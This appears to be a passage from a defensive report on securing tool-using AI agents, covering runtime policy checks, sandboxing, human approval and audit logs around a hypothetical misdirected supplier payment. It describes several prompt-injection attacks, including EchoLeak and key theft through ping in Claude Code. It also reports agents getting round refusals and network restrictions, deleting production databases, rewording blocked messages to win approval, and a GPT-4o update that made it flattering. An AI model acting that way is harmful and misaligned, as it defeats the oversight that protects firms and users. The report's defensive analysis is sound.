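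The two-state rule is also too broad, because it prevents the agent from asking a supplier about that supplier's own contract. A narrower rule would compare the recipient with the other party to the contract, so the checker would have to store data as well as a state. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, built a system that does this. Its policies are patterns over sequences of tool calls, and a policy can save the result of one call and test a later call against it. For the task "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender on that list, and only in an amount that appears there. A list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to any account.

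State must also pass between agents when one delegates work to another. If an e-mail sub-agent started its own run in the open state, it could send information that the purchasing agent was blocked from sending. Information must also pass back to the agent that delegated the work, because a sub-agent may have read something confidential and returned a summary. Kaptein and colleagues say that at least sensitivity levels and barrier tags should pass back, but they consider the rest of the problem unsolved.

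### How small risks add up

Checking matters more in long runs. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 5% in 10 steps, 39% in 100 steps (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) and 92% in 500 steps. The 0.5% is an illustration, not a measured rate, but agents do take hundreds of steps.

Without the independence assumption, a 0.5% risk at every step could mean anything from a 0.5% to a 50% chance of a violation somewhere in 100 steps. The chance is 0.5% if one run in 200 goes wrong at every step and the others never do, and 50% if no run contains more than one violation. Real violations probably cluster, since a forged e-mail at step 12 raises the risk of every payment after it. There would then be fewer bad runs than if the steps were independent, but each would do more damage, and it would make sense for a checker with information about step 12 to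 treat the rest of the run differently.

A uniform rate also treats reading a file and sending money as equally risky. It leaves out the violations that most concern Kaptein and colleagues, in which no single step is a violation by itself.

The paper's formula has the same problem, because the combined score is a true probability only if the policies are independent. Twenty policies that each return 5% produce a combined score of 64%. If all twenty scores reflect the same fact, such as an outside recipient, the real risk may still be near 5%. The paper warns that a large set of policies could block an action that no single policy would have blocked.

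### One check, step by step

The usual place for a check is the tool boundary, between the model's request for an action and the software that carries it out. For the 4,800-euro payment, a check might go as follows:

1. **Intercept.** The software holds the payment request and passes it to a checker outside the agent's own process. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a check inside that process can fail along with the agent, and that the team that changes the agent can change the check too.
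2. **Gather context.** The checker takes the agent's identity from its authenticated connection, since an agent could put any name in the request itself. It adds the amount, the account number, the state of the run and the account on file in the firm's supplier register.
3. **Decide.** The rule requires the two account numbers to match, and they don't. If the firm had no rule for this type of action, the checker would refuse by default.
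4. **Act.** The checker holds the payment and asks a clerk to confirm the new account.
5. **Record.** It stores the request, the state of the run, the version of the rule and the decision.

The source of the comparison value in step 2 matters. A weaker rule might require only that the account number had appeared earlier in the run. The forged e-mail contains the number, so the payment would pass. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, demonstrated this weakness on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which hidden instructions are meant to redirect an agent. Planting one line made a simple check of where data came from miss 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that had produced it stopped the attack, and the check caught as many violations as before without raising more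 false alarms.

Checks at the tool boundary can't catch everything. If the agent gives the clerk a misleading summary and she makes the payment herself, there is no tool call to stop. If the agent writes a script that makes fifty payments and runs it in one call, the checker may register only one action. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in an environment that exposes each operation as a separate step.

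A check before the action may also come too early, because conditions can change while the action is under way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,000 simulated robot trials. Its system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and rival systems that checked before execution did equally well. But when behaviour drifted during execution, continued monitoring cut the rate of unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. Most office tool calls finish too quickly for this to matter, but a long batch of transfers might not.

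### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule always gives the same decision on the same facts, so an auditor can repeat the check and see why the checker allowed an action. Each rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has a trigger, a condition and a response. One example starts when an agent is about to transfer money, tests whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user to confirm if not. The purchasing firm could write the same rule with "approved supplier" in place of "family member".

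A fixed rule cannot determine whether an e-mail to a supplier gives away the terms of someone else's contract. A language model acting as judge can try, but it may misread the text, follow an instruction hidden in it, or give different answers when asked again. Sapien limits these risks by asking the judge a single yes-or-no question about the specific values at issue. Kaptein and colleagues, who insist on repeatable decisions, would record the judge's answer as a step in the path and have a fixed rule act on it. An auditor could then repeat the rule's decision, though not necessarily the judge's.

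Models can also write the rules. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model drafts a policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether each change narrows or widens what the agent may do. Changes that narrow its permissions take effect at once, but changes that widen them need approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that hostile text in a tool result could loosen them. The solver detects any loosening, but the protection then depends on whoever decides whether to approve it.

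Tiffany and colleagues reduce that risk by drafting the policy before the agent reads anything from outside. They make an exception when the user's request points to a source, such as a to-do list. Sapien then writes that part of the policy after the agent fetches the list, so anyone who can edit the list may be able to influence what the agent is allowed to do.

Rules written by models can also be too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules that caught 87.26% of risky code, but some recognised only the sensitive files that had appeared in the examples. For a robot, the model turned a vague warning about spilling liquids into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. A person who knew the task would probably have noticed both mistakes, which is a reason to have someone review generated rules before they take effect.

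### What the checker can do

The simplest outcomes are to allow an action or refuse it. A refusal is more useful if it includes a reason, because the agent can then correct itself. Sapien returns its refusals to the agent for this purpose. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a checker that also returns the missing prerequisite or corrected parameters. For instance, the purchasing agent might learn that it must look up the supplier's registered account before paying.

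Asking a person for approval suits an action that is within the agent's task but hard to undo. Pausing makes more sense when the run may be compromised, since the checker can save the run's state while someone examines the e-mails the agent has read. Revoking credentials cuts the agent off from the services that accept them. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch at every authorisation, so revocation takes effect at the next action instead of when the credential expires.

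Some rules require a follow-up to an action. The firm may require the agent to enter each payment in the ledger, but by the time the entry is overdue, the payment has already gone through and can no longer be refused. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out that some systems can require a condition before an action but not a follow-up to it. MENTOR handles this by preventing the agent from ending its run while the task is incomplete.

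### What the tests have found

Three systems have results for both security and useful work. In the table, "attack success" is the share of attempts in which hidden instructions made the agent carry out the attacker's task. ASB is another benchmark of attacks on agents, and Toolathlon is a set of long tasks that use many tools.

| System | Test | Violations | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (AgentSpec) | Robot tasks | Hazardous tasks completed fell from as much as 78.57%, depending on the hazard, to 0% | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
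| Shi and colleagues (Progent) | AgentDojo | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Shi and colleagues (Progent) | ASB | Attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Roughly unchanged |
| Tiffany and colleagues (Sapien) | AgentDojo | Policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks | Within a few percent of an unrestricted agent |
| Tiffany and colleagues (Sapien) | Toolathlon | Policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks | Within a few percent of an unrestricted agent |

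These figures cannot be used to rank the systems because the tests differed. Shi and colleagues counted successful attacks on an agent that sometimes resisted attacks on its own. Tiffany and colleagues used a much harder test: they assumed that the attacker controlled the agent completely and checked whether the policy would let any version of the attack through. Sapien's lower figures on Toolathlon suggest that long tasks are difficult to confine even with memory of earlier steps, though Sapien still stopped about twice as many attacks there as a list of permitted tools did.

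Progent's headline result comes from an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was fairly easy to fool. When the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. That is still a large proportional reduction, but a firm with a more resistant model should expect a smaller absolute gain. In these tests, the approver accepted every request to widen the policy, so the results do not depend on a careful human reviewer.

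AgentSpec is also claimed to have stopped over 90% of unsafe executions in a test on risky code, but by the paper's own counts, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent had not produced the fault being tested for. Human inspectors then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless. Wang and colleagues had also written the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the results are little evidence of how well the rules would catch hazards that nobody has described.

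Fixed rules add very little delay. AgentSpec took an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate its conditions for code, in runs that lasted 25.4 seconds. A model judge adds at least one model call, and human review may add hours. Progent and Sapien also need a model to write their policies, so they must take longer in total than checking a finished rule.

### When the checker is wrong or unavailable

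In Kaptein and colleagues' model, a score of 0.7 should mean that a violation occurs in seven cases out of ten. They concede that nobody yet has enough labelled runs to establish this, and Kyvvu's own software treats its scores as signs of severity rather than probabilities. Until the scores are shown to match actual violation rates, a firm cannot derive a sensible threshold from its risk budget. This is a serious objection to graduated scores but a weak one to rules that only allow or refuse, like the two-state rule above.

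Simple rules can still raise false alarms. In Kekatos and colleagues' replay, five generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. A firm can check for false alarms before enforcing a new rule by letting it flag actions for a while without blocking them. *AgentLTL* (2026) makes rules easier to test because it uses one rule language for both recorded runs and live enforcement. The firm could test a payment rule on last month's invoices and then enforce the same rule.

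The checker can also go down. If agents carry on without it, their payments go unchecked. If they stop, the whole payment process stops until the checker is back, a drawback Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge in their own design. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the only acceptable default where regulators require the control, and recommend backup systems and timeouts that end in a refusal. For supplier invoices, a late payment is usually easier to fix than a payment to a thief.

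Even a checker that works correctly may act on old information. When many agents run at once, one may read restricted data moments before another sends a message, and the shared state may not yet include the read. Making every agent wait for the latest state would prevent this but slow them all down. An attacker who took over the checker would gain even more, since they could approve any action.

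### Agents that look for another route

An agent may retry after a refusal, whereas a person usually reads the message and stops. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that the agents that retry hardest are those attempting an action the system can't govern. If the checker stored a new row for every attempt, an agent in a loop could fill the table. Their design therefore keeps one row for each type of unknown action in an organisation. The row stores parameter names but not values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

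An agent may also look for a way around the refusal. NIST warns that agents given a broad goal may probe several paths to it, exploit vulnerabilities or pick up credentials that someone left behind. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message during a search, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited e-mails. If the purchasing agent cannot e-mail a contract, it might upload the file to a shared folder that the supplier can open. A rule about e-mail would not catch this, so the firm's rule has to cover sending data outside the firm by any tool.

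An agent that can run code poses a larger problem, since it could bypass the checker and call the bank directly. Kaptein and colleagues admit that enforcement works only while the agent stays inside the governed environment. Keeping it there depends on restrictions outside the checker, such as a sandbox.

They also assume that agents do not study the checker and plan actions that stay below its thresholds. In March 2026 they considered this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. Tiffany and colleagues now list incidents in which agents deleted production databases and attacked outside infrastructure. These incidents are a warning against assuming that agents will behave as their designers expected, though they do not prove that any agent was planning around a checker. Kaptein and colleagues suggest simulating how a run is likely to continue before allowing the next step, but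 they do not know how to do this without depending on another unpredictable model.

### Approval requests that people stop reading

Handing doubtful cases to a person can prevent attacks if that person is a reliable reviewer. In Progent's best result, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0% with manual approval. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never grant unrestricted access to a payment tool and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. The experiment does not show how reliable a busy clerk would be.

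NIST expects people who approve an agent's actions to get worse at it with practice. It compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send someone repeated login prompts until she approves one to make them stop. Agents that ask too often teach people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving, and an approval no longer shows that anyone accepted responsibility for the action. An agent that can ask a person for help can also ask for her password, which creates another risk.

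Even a careful reviewer may be asked for approval too late. Kaptein and colleagues note that the run may already contain a violation by the time the approval request appears, and that an attacker can lead the agent to a violation through a series of harmless-looking steps. They treat asking for approval as one action a policy can require, so the policy still has to determine when to ask and what to show the reviewer.

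Fewer approval requests would help. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval. But if forty copies of the purchasing agent each produced a hundred updates a day, someone would still have to answer 240 requests daily. Sapien returns refusals to the agent instead of the user, and leaves confirming high-stakes actions to a separate policy. NIST mentions another approach, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions.

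The content of an approval request matters as much as how often requests come. A clerk who sees "Approve payment of 4,800 euros for invoice 1182?" will probably approve it, because the invoice is real and the amount is correct. A better request would show that the account differs from the one on file and that the new account number came from an e-mail received that morning. She could then call the supplier on a phone number the firm already had.

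## The case for limiting agents before they run

Supporters of static limits want to rely on them as much as possible, so that preventing harm depends less on someone catching a bad action in time. For example, a sub-agent that can pay only approved accounts cannot send money to a thief's account, even if a busy clerk signs off on the payment.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, proposes treating the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats programs. An operating system restricts the files and devices a program can use, and the restrictions hold even if the program is hostile. The agent's security then depends on a smaller group of parts, including the sandbox, the policy and a "reference monitor" that checks every request against the policy. The monitor works during the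 run, so the approach overlaps with runtime enforcement. But an authorised person sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive.

With such a limit, it matters much less what caused a bad request. The monitor refuses a payment to an unlisted account whether the request came from a forged e-mail, a dishonest employee or the model's own mistake. Defences built into the model are less dependable. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite a study in which attackers beat a combination of two such defences every time and bypassed twelve other probabilistic defences with similar ease.

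The position paper also reviews eleven attacks on commercial agents. It classifies all eleven as letting information flow where it should not have, and at least six as exploiting access the agent did not need. The analysis is retrospective, and the paper does not test whether tighter limits would have stopped the attacks.

### Fewer permissions

Under least privilege, the purchasing agent might be allowed to read the invoice mailbox and supplier contracts and to request payments, but not to read the payroll or change the supplier register. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix suggests enforcing such limits through the user account each agent runs under.

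A list of approved accounts would have stopped the 4,800-euro payment if the account number came from a forged e-mail or belonged to an employee's friend. It might not have helped if a drifting agent copied the number from an expired contract, because the old account could still be on the list.

Anyone who can edit the list can redirect payments, so the list needs protection. Accounts departments have long relied on separation of duties: the person who registers suppliers cannot also pay them. The firm could apply the same rule to the purchasing agent and to the employees who instruct it. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, lacked this separation because it could edit its own settings file. An attacker could inject instructions that made Amp add commands to the list of those it ran automatically.

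### Sandboxes

Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner told IT Brew that organisations can isolate an agent with familiar tools such as firewall rules and network segmentation, which divides a network into zones. Beardslee lets his agents communicate only with specific targets through specific ports.

A sandbox can stop an agent from bypassing the payment checker. It would not have stopped the 4,800-euro payment, because the sub-agent needs access to the bank and the payment went through the permitted route. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same weakness for data. If the sandbox permits e-mail, a hijacked agent can send confidential material in an ordinary-looking message.

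### Planning before reading

In the usual agent loop, the model reads new text immediately before it chooses each action, which gives an injected instruction its best chance of success. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, propose that the model write a complete program before it sees any outside content. Ordinary software then runs the program. Another model may interpret text along the way, but it has no tools and can return only data in a preset form, such as an amount. For the week's invoices, the program might be:

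1. Fetch the unread supplier e-mails.
2. Extract the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount from each invoice.
3. Find the supplier's account number.
4. If the amount is under 5,000 euros and matches the contract, pay it. Otherwise, send the invoice to a clerk.

A forged e-mail cannot add a step to this program, such as sending a contract to a stranger. But if step 3 takes the account number from the e-mail instead of the supplier register, the thief gets the 4,800 euros even though every step ran as planned.

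Piet and colleagues call this second kind of attack outcome manipulation, and they do not claim to prevent it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) adds that hostile content can steer a model's judgement without containing any instruction. For example, a forged notice that a supplier has changed banks may contain only a false statement, which could deceive a clerk as easily as a model.

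The approach also requires tasks that a model can plan in advance. Piet and colleagues examined 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shops, forums and other websites. They judged that 699 of them (81%) could run as fixed programs without a model, and that the other 161 needed a model only to interpret text. In their judgment, no task required new planning during the run. Six annotators reached these figures by reading the tasks, without running an agent, and assumed that every site offered a complete programming interface. The forum's actual interface supports only 33% of the 129 forum tasks.

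Fixed programs are also brittle. If a user asks for "furnture", the program may search for that word, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would correct the spelling and try again. Some requests don't suit a fixed program at all, such as an instruction to read one's e-mails and do whatever they ask. A request to settle this week's invoices is a much better fit.

### One model to read, another to act

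The programmer Simon Willison proposed a related separation in 2023. One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, a 2025 system, builds on this idea by having its planning model write a Python program from the user's request. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.

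Separating the models would not by itself have stopped the wrong payment, because the reading model could still pass on the thief's account number as data. The tags would let the firm set a stricter rule that forbids payment to any account number that came from an e-mail. That rule would have stopped the transfer if the number came from the forged e-mail.

*CapLite* (2026) tested such a rule on agents built on eight small models, which completed only about a quarter of their tasks even without an attack. Letting values the agents had read fill sensitive fields raised task completion by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4%) then succeeded, including at least one on each model. That rate is hard to accept for a payment agent if attackers can send as many e-mails as they like.

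Delegation can undo the separation. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent handled the database text as data, but pasted the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions and sent the e-mail as well as the Slack message.

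The purchasing agent could make the same mistake when it passes invoice details to the payment sub-agent. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that developers can apply while they are still designing an agent. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

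- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval. The purchasing agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' e-mails, can open confidential contracts and makes payments. Under the rule, the firm should never have let it pay on its own.

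The firm could accept e-mails only from verified senders, which would have stopped the payment if the forged e-mail had failed verification. It could also have a person confirm every payment, as Meta recommends for a travel-booking assistant. Meta warns that a user may confirm blindly, so confirmation would have stopped the 4,800-euro payment only if the clerk had noticed the new account.

Starting a new session between reading and paying would give only limited protection. In the formal model of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a new session empties the model's context, so the model can no longer follow any instructions it read earlier. But the values it saved stay in memory, and the plan can still use them. The thief's account number could therefore carry over into the new session.

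Meta also says that satisfying the rule is not enough to protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that reads only the firm's own files could still take an account number from an expired contract.

### What the limits cost

Three sets of tests measured both security and useful work. *SPA* (2026) fixes a plan first and can then also check where each value came from. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, hides untrusted text from the planning model and accounts for the security policy when it plans. Its results below are for OpenAI's o4-mini on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents.

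| System | Comparison | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues (CaMeL on each agent) | No CaMeL, average of five models | 12.9% to 0.2% | Down 21.6 points on a separate test |
| *SPA* | Fixed plan without data checks | 0.4% to 0% | 53.0% to 29.0% |
| Kolluri and colleagues (Prudentia, GitLab tasks) | Ordinary agent | 25.0% to 0% | 64.6% to 72.9% |
| Kolluri and colleagues (Prudentia, Reddit tasks) | Ordinary agent | 52.8% to 0% | 36.1% to 63.9% |

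Multi-CaMeL cut the attack rate in the first row to 0.0%, but the share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points. The loss was smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, whose completion rate fell by 13.4 points with CaMeL on each agent. These models also had less to gain, because without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in 1.5% of cases and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

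The SPA result is more discouraging for a purchasing agent. With a fixed plan alone, 0.4% of attacks succeeded, but all four successful attacks were in banking tasks. The data checks stopped those four but also ended about 53% of runs early, typically because the agent tried to use untrusted data in a call to a sensitive tool. Paying an invoice requires such a call because the amount comes from the supplier. The firm would need an exception for amounts that match the contract, but account numbers would still have to come from the register.

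Prudentia completed more tasks than the ordinary agent because hidden instructions did not distract it. But the WASP tasks suited Prudentia, since it only had to upvote or comment on a post, which it could do without reading untrusted text.

Kolluri and colleagues also question the usual baseline for measuring how much a defence reduces task completion. Earlier defences of this type cut completion by up to 30% compared with agents that faced no restrictions, but in practice many agents must ask a person before each consequential action. On AgentDojo, with o3-mini as the model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every such action. Asking less often improves security as well as convenience, because people tend to stop reading approval requests when they are frequent.

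*INFUSE* (2026) found no such benefit for command-line agents when it tested adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on five models. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models for which *INFUSE* measured it. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations. The results may also reflect how hard it is to write a narrow policy for a command line, where one tool can do almost anything.

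### Permissions that nobody can list in advance

Booth and colleagues asked how to set permissions for an unpredictable agent, and there is still no general answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes translating ordinary-language requests into exact policies as an open research problem. For example, what a rule like "do not share sensitive data" prohibits depends on what counts as sensitive in each case.

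Testing cannot fully solve this either. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note that agents combine tools, sub-agents and data sources while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. If a firm responds by granting broad permissions, it loses much of the protection, but keeping permissions narrow will interrupt legitimate work.

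As a compromise for work that depends on untrusted text, Prudentia lets a person endorse the text itself. Someone who receives an e-mail listing ten jobs can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions, but if the e-mail is forged, they have approved everything in it. Fixed permissions also cannot easily catch harm from a combination of permitted actions. Rules that depend on the agent's earlier steps are better at catching it.

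### Finding out that a boundary has failed

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code once required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses. The software enforced this policy as written, but its developers had mistakenly let the ping command run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it asked ping to contact. The computer would then send the keys to the attacker when it tried to look up that address.

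A more capable agent may find such gaps without an attacker's help, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they used a shared package service to get around network restrictions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the escape resulted from incomplete enforcement and does not prove that containment cannot work. It concedes that a complete boundary is difficult to build and validate, especially around large, general-purpose services.

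When a boundary fails in this way, it produces no refusal, and its own log shows only permitted actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify that an agent's tasks stay within permitted bounds. Verifying this requires evidence from outside the boundary. For the purchasing agent, the firm could compare the bank statement with the supplier register every day, check network records for traffic to unexpected addresses, and send test payments that the system should refuse. Refusals are also worth monitoring, since a sudden run of them may mean that someone has redirected an agent, even though no money has moved. If a faulty rule let the sub-agent pay unlisted accounts, a firm without these checks might first learn of it when the real supplier asked why the invoice was unpaid.

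## The case for detailed audit trails, and what they must record

Supporters of detailed audit trails expect some bad payments to pass every identity check, rule and limit. When one does, the firm can learn what went wrong only from what it saved during the run. The copy of the purchasing agent that sent the 4,800 euros to someone else may have ended weeks before the supplier asks about its unpaid invoice. That copy's prompt no longer exists, later runs may have overwritten its notes in memory, and an employee may have deleted the email it read. The bank still has a record of the payment, but that record would look the same whatever had gone wrong.

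When conventional software fails, engineers can often reproduce the failure by running the program again with the same input. An agent may act differently the next time, and its input is harder to recover. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that manipulated text may be in a model's context (all the text available to the model at that moment) only before or during the harmful action.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a program cannot check whether an agent followed a rule if the log lacks a field the rule depends on. Suppose the rule is "a payment to a new account needs a clerk's prior approval". If no relevant entry has a field for approvals, a check of whether the agent complied or broke the rule is always inconclusive, even if the log contains millions of other events. The firm therefore has to decide what it may need to know before it chooses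 a log format.

A partial exception is a method from Nian and colleagues that embeds hidden statistical signals in the text agents generate, so that an auditor can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With all agent identifiers removed, its accuracy was still 21.5–24.5%, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. But the method works only if the signals were switched on before the run, and it cannot show whether an agent followed a rule.

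### Two lists of what to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. It covers three types of cause. System factors exist before the run, such as the training data, the standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the run, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

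One payment can involve all three. The purchasing firm may have had no filter for suspicious e-mails, a forged e-mail may have arrived, and the agent may have treated it as a genuine notice of new bank details.

To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues ask for three bodies of information:

- Activity logs, with the inputs and outputs of every component, including prompts, outside material, reasoning text and actions.
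- System documentation, with the exact model version, its settings and a log of recent changes.
- Tool information, such as what each tool returned, how the agent gained access to it, and its state before and after use.

They would include only part of this in an incident report and have developers keep the rest for investigators, because complete logs contain sensitive material.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why public accounts of a failure are not enough to establish its cause. An attacker could extract confidential data by sending an e-mail with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the published information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or had identified them and complied anyway. They would need the e-mail, intermediate prompts, outputs and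 reasoning text to find out.

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a security incident report should contain. The list includes memory reads and writes, because an attacker can plant text in one run that takes effect in another. It also includes delegation and trust boundaries, so that investigators can find where a breach began, and messages between agents, because their interactions can cause harm even when each agent works as expected.

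They describe the 2025 framework as one for incidents that do not involve security, which is only partly fair, because its case study, EchoLeak, was a security vulnerability. Ezell and colleagues also wanted logs from every model in a system, but their list has no separate entries for memory, delegation or messages between agents. An investigator who followed it could find a malicious e-mail among an agent's inputs, but would have less evidence if the e-mail had altered the agent's memory a month earlier.

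The newer list also includes the tools the designers allowed the agent to use and those it did use, as well as its permitted and actual autonomy. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason for recording what happened as well as what was allowed: an inventory of components does not capture the state an agent builds up as it runs.

Both lists rest on expert judgement. Neither group tested whether investigators who have these fields reach better conclusions, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be mandatory. An identifier or fingerprint should replace the agent's authentication tokens on their list, because it is enough to establish which token the agent used and is safer to keep in a log.

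### What each field is for

The table combines the two lists with the requirements of Nian and colleagues. Its last column contains details that a simple log could easily leave out.

| Field | Question it answers | Details to include |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and delegation | Which agent instance acted, for whom, and who gave it the authority? | Every grant in the chain, with its limits and expiry |
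| Instruction | What did the principal ask for? | The exact words, and the standing instructions in force |
| Material read | What could have influenced the choice? | The source and version of each item, and whether it reached the model |
| Model and configuration version | Which system made the choice? | The provider's exact version, the settings and recent changes |
| Tool arguments and results | What did the agent request, and what happened? | Refused attempts, errors and retries |
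| Policy decision and version | Which rule allowed the action? | The facts the rule used, and its wording at the time |
| Approvals | Did a person accept the action, and what did she know? | What the request displayed, and an explicit entry when no approval was needed |
| Memory changes | Did one run affect another? | Each read and write, with the original source of the stored text |
| Sub-agents | Which other agents contributed? | Messages in both directions |
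| Designed and actual autonomy | What could the agent do alone, and what did it do alone? | Changes in its permissions during the run |

An audit trail must record what the model actually received, not just which files were available, because the software around the model may leave a document out when the prompt is full or pass on only a summary. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that keeps a manifest for each call to the model. The manifest lists every item the software considered, whether and why it was included or left out, and whether the model received the full text, a condensed version or a truncated one. If the manifest shows that the forged e-mail never reached the purchasing agent's model, investigators can rule out the e-mail as the cause.

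Versions matter because a supplier can change a model without changing its name. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A firm that records only "GPT-4o" cannot tell whether a bad decision came before or after such an update.

Refused attempts can change the meaning of a permitted action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an e-mail, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the text and gets a person's approval. An auditor who has only the final e-mail cannot tell whether the agent corrected a fault or looked for wording that would get through.

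Missing entries are also ambiguous. If a log contains no approval for a payment, nobody may have approved it, or the software may have failed to record the approval. An explicit entry such as "no approval required" resolves this. The record should also include what the approver saw and how long she took to answer, since a hurried approval may mean little.

### The record of the 4,800-euro payment

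Here is a full record for the hypothetical payment, assuming a forged e-mail was to blame and the firm's only payment rule concerned the amount. Every entry also contains the run's identifier, 5521, and the name of the component that wrote it.

| Entry | Time | Called from | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction | 08:50 | – | Clerk 204 tells purchasing agent, copy 17, to "settle this week's invoices". Copy 17 may request payments of up to 5,000 euros each without approval. |
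| 2. Configuration | 08:50 | 1 | Exact model version and settings; standing instructions, version 31; tool list, version 8. |
| 3. Material read | 08:52 | 1 | Copy 17 fetches unread supplier e-mails and receives 14. Message 9 came from an unverified outside address, reached the model in full and gives a new account ending 0417. |
| 4. Material read | 08:55 | 1 | Copy 17 opens the supplier's contract, version 3, still in force. It gives an account ending 2296. |
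| 5. Memory change | 08:57 | 1 | Copy 17 saves "supplier's account now ends 0417". The recording software finds this number in message 9 and nowhere else in the run. |
| 6. Delegation | 09:01 | 1 | Copy 17 starts payment sub-agent, copy 3, on behalf of clerk 204. Copy 3 may make one payment of 4,800 euros to the account ending 0417, for invoice 1182, until 09:04. |
| 7. Policy decision | 09:02 | 6 | Payment rule, version 12: "allow up to 5,000 euros". Amount tested: 4,800. Result: allow. No approval required. |
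| 8. Tool call | 09:02 | 6 | Copy 3 asks the bank to pay 4,800 euros to the account ending 0417. The bank accepts and returns a reference number. |

An ordinary payment log would contain little more than entry 8, but the firm needs the other entries to know what to fix. Entry 4 shows that the model had access to the correct account number, so the fault was not a missing document. Entry 7 shows that the rule worked as written but never checked the account. Entry 5 is the most urgent because the false number is still in memory. Unless someone deletes it, the agent may pay the thief again next week, even without rereading the forged e-mail.

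The record also shows how much autonomy the agent actually had, since no person did anything between 08:50 and the transfer. If the firm's design document required a clerk to confirm any new account, the discrepancy between that document and entry 7 would itself be an audit finding.

### Telling drift, misuse and compromise apart

Entry 8 could have been identical if the agent had drifted or a dishonest employee had instructed it. The best place to begin is where the account number first entered the run.

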